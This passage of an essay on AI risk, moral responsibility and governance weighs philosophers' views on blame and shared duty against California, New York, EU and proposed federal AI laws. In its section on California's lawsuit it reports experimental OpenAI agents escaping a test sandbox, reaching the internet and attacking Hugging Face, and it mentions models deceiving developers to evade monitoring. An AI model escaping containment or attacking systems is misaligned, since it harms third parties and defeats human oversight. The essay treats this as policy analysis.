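Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that forecasts of catastrophe are already shaping policy. In 2023, for example, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about the risk of extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues worry that such forecasts draw attention away from present harms. They may be right, but a forecast of catastrophe that leads to safety laws tends to prevent what it predicts, so it is not self-fulfilling.

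Warnings can also backfire. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. Technology and Society recounts that the letter helped to set off the Manhattan Project, that Germany never mounted a sustained effort, and that Einstein came to regret signing. The letter was only part of the cause, because the American programme stayed small until British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. But Einstein had recommended faster research as the answer to the danger. A warning about AI is likely to speed up development in a similar way if its author's remedy is to build the technology before China does.

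O'Sullivan stresses that executives who warn about superintelligence also profit from seeming indispensable. That is true, and outsiders should check their claims more carefully because of it, but it doesn't make the claims wrong. Moore had a strong commercial reason to predict better chips, and the chips got better. Huang had an equally strong commercial reason to dismiss the danger of superintelligence.

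### Recruiting for a certainty

Drago argues that people who call an outcome inevitable but recruit for it, as Mechanize does, don't really believe their own claim, because if they did, they would see no need to act. Karl Marx likewise called the revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start it, and Calvin believed in predestination but preached constantly.

Calvin and the Marxist Plekhanov both explained why people would work for an outcome they consider certain. Calvin held that God used preaching to reach the people he had chosen, and Plekhanov that revolutionaries' efforts were among the causes of the revolution. Barnett and colleagues give a simpler reason. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about. If only the date is open, they can recruit people without contradicting their claim that the outcome is certain.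 Suppose full automation would arrive in 2045 without Mechanize and in 2043 with it. An engineer who thinks automation will save lives then has a good reason to join, even if she is certain that it will happen anyway.

But their opponents can use the same reasoning. If a few hundred engineers can bring automation forward by two years by joining, others can delay it by staying away, and anyone who thinks society needs longer to prepare has a good reason to stay away. Automation is also certain only if enough engineers somewhere agree to build it. They probably will, but that is a prediction about what engineers will decide, and *The future of AI is already written* is an attempt to influence their decision.

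## Who is responsible for an outcome that no one chose?

An engineer who accepts the argument of *The future of AI is already written* might join Mechanize and decide that she is not responsible for the jobs her work eliminates, since somebody else would have eliminated them anyway. Whether she is right depends on whether "responsible" means that she caused the losses, deserves blame for them, or has a duty to help put them right.

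The historian E.H. Carr's example of a road accident in *What Is History?* (1961) helps to separate these meanings. Jones drives home from a party after drinking too much. His brakes are faulty, although a garage overhauled the car a week earlier, and at a blind corner he kills Robinson, who was crossing the road to buy cigarettes. The drink, the brakes, the corner and Robinson's wish to smoke all helped to cause the death. Jones probably deserves blame, and the garage may too, but nobody would blame Robinson for going to buy cigarettes. The road authority may have done nothing wrong in designing the road, but it now has a duty to make the corner safer.

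Suppose accident records showed that somebody was almost certain to die at that corner within the year. This structural explanation would add a cause, but Jones would still have killed Robinson. It would reduce his blame only if it showed that he could not have known about the danger, or could have avoided it only by making a great sacrifice. It would also strengthen the road authority's duty, because it would show that punishing Jones won't protect the next pedestrian.

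### Berlin and Carr

Isaiah Berlin feared that impersonal explanations would undermine blame altogether. In "Historical Inevitability" (1954), he argued that we praise and blame people only because we assume they could have chosen differently. If large historical forces determine what everyone does, blaming Napoleon for a massacre makes no more sense than blaming an earthquake. Berlin didn't claim to have disproved determinism, but he pointed out that hardly anyone who professes it stops blaming people. He also thought that talk of irresistible forces gave people an excuse to avoid responsibility.

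Carr replied that everything people do has causes, and that we hold them responsible anyway. If Smith, who is usually polite, insults your appearance one morning, you will look for a cause, perhaps trouble with his wife. Even after you find one, Carr thought, blame depends on whether some outside compulsion or Smith's own personality made him do it. He added that criminologists study the causes of crime without assuming that criminals are innocent.

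Carr was right that an act isn't excused merely because something caused it. But his distinction between compulsion and personality is hard to apply in a competitive industry. A founder who cuts short a safety test because a rival is close is under outside pressure, but that pressure affects him only because he wants to win. How far it excuses him depends on what he would have lost by finishing the test. He has a poor excuse for risking other people's lives if he would have lost only a few weeks' lead, and a somewhat better one if he would have lost the company.

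Berlin and Carr also disagreed about whom historians should judge. Berlin thought historians had a duty to condemn men such as Genghis Khan and Stalin for their massacres. Carr thought they should judge institutions and policies instead, because condemning one villain can excuse everybody else. He said that Germans after the war welcomed denunciations of Hitler's wickedness as an alternative to judging the society that had produced him. Blaming one founder for the AI race could likewise excuse the investors who funded it, although blaming only the race could excuse the founder's part in it.

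*Mr Carr's Big Battalions* (Berlin, 1962), a review of Carr's book, set these questions aside and attacked Carr's idea of progress. Carr held that people can define the goals of progress only as they move towards them. Berlin replied that this view makes whatever happens the right goal, so a good historian sides with the winners. Carr also thought that each generation must make sacrifices for later ones, and Berlin asked who would sacrifice whom, on what scale and for how remote a future. Anyone who says that automation will be worth the disruption has to answer the same questions. Carr himself conceded that the people who make sacrifices for progress rarely benefit from it.

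### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the engineer's excuse through the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist wishes his country would stop this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover observed that a hired killer could say the same, and most of us would not take it seriously. Yet he thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he did, would find the excuse hard to refute.

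Glover thought the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", failed. The scientist is proposing only that a biologist may make weapons when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, not that all biologists should make them. If everyone followed that rule, the result would be the same as before. Ignoring what other people will do can also be disastrous. If a country disarms because the world would be better if every country did, its enemies may destroy it.

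Glover had a better answer for people who say that their own contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover proposed that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes to it has done a share of it. Each bandit has therefore done a hundredth of the harm to each of the 100 villagers.

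A technology's arrival date is also a matter of degree. If 200 engineers together bring full automation forward by two years, each has brought it forward by 3.65 days on average. Nobody would notice one engineer's contribution, but it matters if the two years do.

Some outcomes, such as election results, depend instead on a threshold. One extra vote for a candidate who is winning easily changes nothing, and Glover accepted that someone who knows this has no reason to vote for the sake of the result. But people seldom know how close they are to a threshold. If a researcher's refusal has a 5% chance of preventing a harm to a million people, the expected difference is 50,000 people, even though her refusal will probably achieve nothing. At a 0.1% chance, it is still 1,000 people. When the possible harm is this large, she needs to be almost certain that someone else will do the work before she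 can ignore her own part in it.

AI companies don't behave as if their best researchers were easy to replace. Drago notes that Meta offered one researcher $1 billion, and reportedly had to add $500 million before he accepted. The offer shows how much Meta valued him, but not that the field would have advanced more slowly without him, since he might have done similar work for a competitor. As with founders, the evidence on replaceability suggests a range of plausible delays if the person had been absent, and very rarely no delay at all.

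### What people do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) defended judging acts by their expected effects in *What We Together Do*. He imagined ten miners trapped together by rising water, equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two saves five on average, so the rescuer should close the third, even though one of the others would save all ten. Parfit thought blame depends on what someone had reason to believe at the time. By that standard, we should judge OpenAI's founders on what they could have known in 2015, not on everything that followed.

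Parfit had earlier thought that expected effects were not enough. In one of his examples, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, so each can say that his own shot made no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that each man acts wrongly because they kill him together. By 1988 he had decided that this appeal to what people do together was a mistake, and that it is enough to ask what each person ought to do. He also held that only individuals deserve blame, so a group is blameless if each of its members is.

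His later view is harsher on the two gunmen than it may seem. Neither can be sure that the other will fire and hit, so each shot has some chance of changing the outcome. The same is true of two companies building the same dangerous system, because either might fail, run out of money or decide to stop.

Parfit also described two ways people can get stuck with a bad result. If outcomes are a landscape in which higher ground is better, some groups are in a flat valley, where one person acting differently changes nothing. The men hauling Tolstoy's log are in this position when ten pull and six would be enough. Other groups are on a lower peak, where one person acting differently makes things worse, although everyone could reach a higher peak by moving together. A careful AI company may be on a lower peak if stopping alone would leave the lead to a reckless rival. It then has a good reason not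 to stop alone, and an equally good reason to try to get all the companies to stop together.

### The case for refusing

Refusing a job has effects even if someone else takes it. Glover noted that the scientist could use his time for something useful, which another applicant might not have done. His colleagues might think less highly of weapons research, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also spread. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". When nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to resign in 2023, the early signatures may have made it safer for others to sign.

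He admitted that these effects don't always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. A scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and almost no hope of other work, may be right to accept. But most researchers at leading AI companies can find other well-paid work, and people notice when they resign.

Some people would refuse whatever the consequences. Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident, said that the lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admired him but distrusted the principle, because other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. He recalled a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

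Glover concluded that we should judge acts and people separately. A researcher who turns down a job because she is horrified by what it might lead to may be admirable and still make the wrong choice, if she would have prevented an accident that her replacement allows. Someone who takes the job for money may happen to make the system safer and deserve no praise for it.

### Doing it more carefully than the next person

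The strongest defence of building a dangerous technology is that someone worse would otherwise build it. Sam Altman made a version of this argument in 2015, when he proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google. If the researcher has a 5% chance of preventing the harm by refusing the job, and a 7% chance by taking it and insisting on better tests, she should take it. Refusing would save 50,000 people in expectation, and accepting would save 70,000.

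A company can use this defence only if someone else really is about to build the technology and is less careful. Founders are poor judges of this, because believing that their rivals are reckless flatters them. The company must also stay careful when doing so becomes expensive, which is when the competitive pressure to be less careful will be strongest.

A careful company must also not add more risk by speeding up the race than it removes by being careful. Suppose three careless companies are equally likely to build a dangerous system first, and each would run a 10% risk of disaster if it did. If a careful company with a 4% risk replaces one of them, the overall risk falls to (4 + 10 + 10)/3, or 8%. But if its arrival makes all three companies hurry, adding 3 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk becomes (7 + 13 + 13)/3, or 11%, which is higher than the original 10%. The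 careful company lowers the overall risk only if the hurry adds less than 2 points.

Nobody has measured that figure for OpenAI or Anthropic, so their defence is plausible but unproven. The defence would be more convincing if a company said in advance what evidence would make it stop, and let outsiders check whether that evidence had appeared.

Someone who joins a company to restrain it faces another difficulty. Glover considered a scientist who takes the weapons job intending to work as slowly as he can without being fired. He would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and Glover doubted that the scientist could keep this habit out of the rest of his life. An AI researcher who argues openly for more testing avoids this problem, but she needs enough influence for somebody to listen.

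### Who has to justify the speed?

Drago thinks inevitability is attractive partly because it leaves nobody to blame. He compares "the incentives made me do it" with "I was just following orders". If anything, incentives are usually the weaker excuse. A soldier who disobeys may go to prison or be shot, while an engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize can work somewhere else.

But Barnett and colleagues aren't really asking to be excused, because they think full automation will be good and want its benefits sooner. If they deserve credit for the lives its early arrival saves, they are also responsible for any harm its early arrival causes.

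In *Water Above the Ocean*, a blogger makes a similar argument while accepting a good deal of technological determinism. The blogger thinks how a society produces things largely shapes it. Growing rice, for example, requires neighbours to share irrigation, while wheat suits separate family farms. But the blogger rejects Barnett and colleagues' comparison of civilisation to a stream that must reach the valley floor, because plenty of water is in clouds, mountain lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years.

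How an outcome comes about also matters, even if the outcome is inevitable. The blogger thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Speeding up automation gives people less time to adapt and prepare, which increases every risk of the transition. The blogger accepts that speeding it up may be worth it, but says the people doing so should argue their case and not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

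The demand is fair, but it also applies to anyone who wants to slow AI down. They have to justify the delay because, as *Water Above the Ocean* acknowledges, delay can kill people too. For instance, taxi and lorry drivers' unions might hold up self-driving cars that would prevent fatal crashes.

A rough calculation shows what a justification might involve. About 170,000 people die each day, or 124 million in two years. Suppose, very generously, that full automation would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Bringing it forward by two years would then save 124 million lives, or about 1.5% of the world's population. If the hurry raised the chance of human extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points, the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved, even without counting future generations. If automation prevented only a tenth of deaths, the limit would be 0.15 percentage points. Neither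 side knows the true figures, so anyone who chooses the speed is risking other people's lives on a guess.

### The problem of many hands

Even if hurrying turns out to be wrong, it may be hard to say who did it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result.

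Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they acted under compulsion. In his view, someone doesn't escape responsibility just because another official would have done the same. He rejected holding only the person at the top responsible, because this overlooks subordinates who knew about a danger and kept quiet, and it may punish a leader for something she could not have known. He also rejected holding the whole organisation responsible, because this treats the person who raised the alarm like the person who ignored it.

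The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a good example. People had decided how to isolate the agents, who would monitor them and when the test would run. Thompson would go through those decisions one by one. An engineer who reported a weakness in the isolation deserves no blame for it, while a manager who read the report and went ahead to save time may deserve a lot.

Such an inquiry may find only small faults. Suppose ten people each accept a 1% risk that seems reasonable on its own. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leads to an accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. None of the ten did anything very bad, but nobody was adding up the risks. Thompson later argued that organisations should make particular people responsible in advance for spotting such defects. Then, if nobody adds up the risks, a particular person has failed to do their job.

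### Duties without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young went further and asked what people owe when no inquiry would find anyone at fault. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she described Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy can't find anywhere affordable near her job, so she buys a car to commute. Then she finds a flat but can't pay the deposit of three months' rent, and she and her children face homelessness. The developer, the landlord and the letting agents have all obeyed the law and treated her decently.

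Young thought that blame was the wrong tool for such cases. In her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, and they can do so only by acting together. She gave four grounds for deciding how much to ask of someone:

- power, meaning how much influence they have over the process;
- privilege, or how much they gain from it;
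- interest, or how much they stand to gain from changing it;
- collective ability, which means belonging to a group that can already act together, such as a union or a church.

Thompson's questions and Young's grounds give different results for the people involved in AI:

| Group | What they might deserve blame for | Main grounds for a duty | What the duty might involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Hiding a danger, or speeding up despite it | Power and privilege | Using a lead to be careful; seeking limits that also bind rivals |
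| Employees | Skipping a test or keeping quiet | Collective ability and privilege | Reporting dangers; organising with staff elsewhere |
| Investors | Rewarding speed after clear warnings | Power and privilege | Making money conditional on outside checks |
| Chip suppliers | Supplying a customer they know to be reckless | Power and privilege | Helping to verify how customers use chips |
| Officials | Ignoring evidence or favouring a company | Power | Making rules that apply to every competitor |
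| Users | Their own misuse | Interest and numbers | Voting, complaining and changing products |

Chip suppliers show the difference most clearly. Nvidia doesn't train the models people fear, and selling a legal product to a willing customer is rarely grounds for blame. But Nvidia profits enormously from the race and supplies much of the hardware, so on Young's model it has a large duty to help make the race safer. Whether the law should also make it pay for any harm is a separate question.

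Employees' duties may be most urgent now, while their companies still depend on them. A single user can do very little by giving up a chatbot, and probably has the best chance of changing anything as a voter.

Under Young's third ground, an office worker who expects AI to take her job has a duty to help change how companies introduce it, because she has a strong interest in that change. This is uncomfortable, since she has little power and may gain nothing. Young thought that people who suffer an injustice understand it best and should take part in ending it. That is a good reason to give office workers a say, but it would be unfair to criticise workers who do nothing as severely as a founder who does nothing.

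The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that Young let people off too easily. Young wanted to set blame aside and look to the future, but Nussbaum saw no reason not to blame someone for the past ten years if she had a duty to help change a process and did nothing in that time. This seems right, and it limits how long anyone can plead that the structure was to blame. A chief executive may deserve little blame for being in a race he didn't start, but if he has the power to propose common limits, he deserves more blame with each year that he doesn't use it.

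## Should governance act on people or on the incentives around them?

A government can impose common limits on AI companies, which a chief executive can't force on his rivals, or it can leave the competition in place and try to make each company behave better. The choice depends partly on what drives AI development. If the danger comes mainly from reckless decisions, governments should deter the people who make them or put better people in charge. If it comes mainly from competition, those better people would face the same pressure to hurry, so governments should change what any company gains by hurrying. Critch divided remedies in much the same way.

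| Measure | Aimed mainly at | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and fines | Actors | Companies pay for causing harm or breaking rules |
| Audits | Actors | Outsiders find what a company missed or hid |
| Whistleblower protection | Actors | Staff can report a danger without losing their jobs |
| Checks on executives | Actors | A board or committee can overrule them |
| Limits on computing or the pace of progress | Structure | No company can get ahead by exceeding the limit |
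| Shared safety rules | Structure | Careful companies don't lose business to careless ones |
| Agreements between states | Structure | No country has to slow down alone |

The distinction between acting on people and acting on incentives is rough, because one measure can do both. A court that makes a single company pay for harm acts on that company, but if every company expects to pay for similar harm, the same law changes incentives across the industry.

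### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

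Developers with revenue of more than $500 million a year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

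Each company writes its own framework, so SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own promises. A company under pressure can promise less, or weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons. Some companies have openly planned for this. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them.

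SB 53's definitions also leave gaps. Kaplan says some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 may fall below the threshold. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So an AI system might break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it under this law.

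The fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. But the law is new, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California carries it out will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires similar frameworks from companies of the same size. It gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and its fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, beginning in 2028.

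The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to withdraw a model, and to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

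However, the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether a laboratory test that escapes onto the internet falls under the exemption or the exception.

None of the four laws limits how fast a company may improve its models, so they are aimed mainly at actors. They still slightly reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. A company that spends a month on EU-required tests knows that its competitors have to do them too, at least if they want European customers.

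### Three bills in Congress

Congress has been slower than the states. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators also had proposals, including a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy and a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, but no timetable for voting on them.

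*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that existed by early December. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

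| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Power to limit the pace of progress | No | No | Yes |

None of them would override stronger state laws, a large change since the summer. In June, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, proposed requiring companies to disclose catastrophic risks, but also barring states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers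 of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act would change competition least. A company might lose a particular model to a government order, but no common standard would stop it from hurrying to build the next one. The MONITOR Act would change the race to release models, since no company could win customers by selling a model before the government had approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Even under the MONITOR Act, though, a company could race to build a model for its own researchers and use it to design a better one.

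The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would alter that race directly. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

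If CAISI used these powers to set the same limit for every company, none could gain by exceeding it, but if it let each company suggest its own limit, they might compete to suggest the loosest. The draft also includes measures aimed at the developers themselves. They would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties for violations.

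Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits on pace could begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then. The commerce secretary, however, could issue emergency orders almost immediately. So for its first year and a half, a law meant to change the whole industry's incentives would rely heavily on one official's judgement.

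It would also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump said in November that he opposed robust regulation, and his opposition alone could keep the structure as it is.

### California's case against OpenAI

California has meanwhile taken action against a single company under laws not written with AI in mind. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

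The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, sets out the main allegations:

- OpenAI had warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years, and knew that the models in the test were dangerous.
- It deliberately left out protections during training and testing that it builds into its public models.
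- It tested the models in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped from their sandbox, the closed system meant to contain them.

The last allegation is the most damaging if the state can prove it. If OpenAI's agents were already getting out, the company knew that this test was unsafe. Knowing for years that AI could be used for hacking may not give a company reason to expect a particular attack. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

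Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

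OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, told the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further problems. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

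That reply is a weak defence against the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because if every laboratory had noticed the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. It is a better argument about the remedy. If other companies run similar tests under similar pressure, an order that binds only OpenAI leaves most of the danger in place.

The prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B shows how this could happen. Each company got 3 if both went slowly and 2 if both raced, while a company that raced alone got 4 and left its rival with 1. Suppose a court penalizes only A, taking away 2 points if it races. A now does better by going slowly whatever B does, but B still does better by racing. A ends up with 1 and B with 4, and B takes the lead. If the penalty applied to both companies, both would go slowly and each would get 3.

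But B may expect to be sued next. If *q* is the chance that B would face the same penalty, racing against a slow A gives B an average payoff of 4 − 2*q*, compared with 3 for going slowly. If *q* is above 50%, B should slow down too. A suit against one company can therefore change the whole industry if the others believe the state will treat them the same way.

They have some reason to believe it. Bonta's office says it is monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But these states are still concentrating on the company whose failure became famous, so a rival might conclude that it only has to avoid getting caught.

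The penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and asks for $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $2.5 billion. California also wants the judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices the state calls unfair and to repay money that people lost because of them. An order about how to run dangerous tests might matter more than the fine, particularly if other companies adopted the same precautions to protect themselves.

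### How measures aimed at actors fail

A check on executives works only if it covers the decision that goes wrong. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025 on conditions that included an internal committee reviewing the safety and security of each model. The Hugging Face hack happened anyway. The committee may have done its job badly, or the danger may have come from how OpenAI ran a test, which a review of the model might not have covered.

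Florida went further in June 2026 by suing Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of hiding ChatGPT's risks and ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If Altman lost and resigned, his successor would have the same investors and competitors. The case would have a more lasting effect if it convinced every chief executive that they could lose their own money for hiding a danger.

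Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount in a lawsuit, and nobody could sue after human extinction. For smaller harms, making lawsuits easier could help. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed this in October.

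Strict rules for one company can also move dangerous work to another. Suppose a rule makes a company give up 100 risky experiments, and rivals then carry out 60 of them. If the rivals are equally careful, the rule has removed 40% of the risk. If each experiment is twice as dangerous when a rival runs it, the total risk has risen by 20%. The rule increases total risk whenever the fraction of the work that moves, multiplied by how many times as dangerous it becomes, is greater than one.

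The same can happen between countries. The EU's AI Act limits this, because a company that moves its headquarters abroad still has to obey the Act if it wants to sell models to Europeans. But the threat of losing European customers means little to a government laboratory, or to a company that keeps its best model for itself.

### How measures aimed at structure fail

A rule for everyone needs somebody to enforce it. All three federal bills give this job to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. A president who thought the danger was a hoax could leave a strict law unenforced. Replacing that president might change AI companies' incentives more than replacing any of their chief executives would.

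The regulator could also abuse its power. An official who can stop any company from releasing a model can influence which company leads, and might favour one whose owner supports the president. Government evaluators inside every leading company would know a great deal about the most capable systems, and that knowledge would be useful to someone planning the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Congress could reduce this danger by setting short time limits on emergency orders, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors say it will include due process.

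Leaving the testing to private evaluators spreads the power more widely but makes the evaluators depend on the companies they test. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and an auditor who wants a company's business again next year has a reason to be lenient. Government testers don't rely on company fees, though they do depend on the government for their jobs.

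A national limit on the pace of AI development also doesn't bind foreign competitors, so Amodei's plan needs either a long American lead or an agreement with China. Such an agreement would probably need a penalty for cheating as well as inspections, because there is no world government to enforce it.

Mengesha proposes a less demanding approach, in which a public authority keeps a register of possible AI disasters, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of vital infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan stating what they would do and at what point. Companies do too little to prepare because preparation benefits nearly everybody, but the company that slows down or pays for it bears the cost. They also don't know how others would respond in an emergency.

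Experiments on climate cooperation give some support for this. Mengesha cites games in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know exactly how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. A register could not show AI companies where the danger begins, but it could show them what their rivals intended to do at a given warning sign.

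This would help most in an assurance game, since companies in a prisoner's dilemma would race anyway. Mengesha also suggests that companies could put down a deposit that they would lose if they failed to carry out their plans. A large enough deposit would work like the penalty for racing and change the game.

### The case for light regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would rather make society resilient than keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that strict controls on who may build or use it would reduce competition and leave everyone relying on a few companies, so a fault in one company's model could do damage everywhere at once. They favour measures that help people learn about problems and recover from them, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures are useful whether AI turns out to be very dangerous or fairly ordinary.

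AI companies make narrower arguments. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a different California law, which makes developers disclose what data they trained their models on. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its data were valuable because they were not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This is a fair objection to publishing everything, but a weaker objection to confidentially showing an inspector evidence of danger.

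Some Republicans argue that laws should not slow American AI companies, because slowing them would give up benefits at home and might leave the most powerful AI to China. Hashim and colleagues mention an article in which Representative Nathaniel Moran urges his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

Anthropic has asked for more regulation than most of its rivals, but the draft bill it circulated in Congress was fairly light. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would also override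 some state laws. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". Such a narrow rule would at least make it harder for a government to block a model because it disliked the company.

### The case for binding limits

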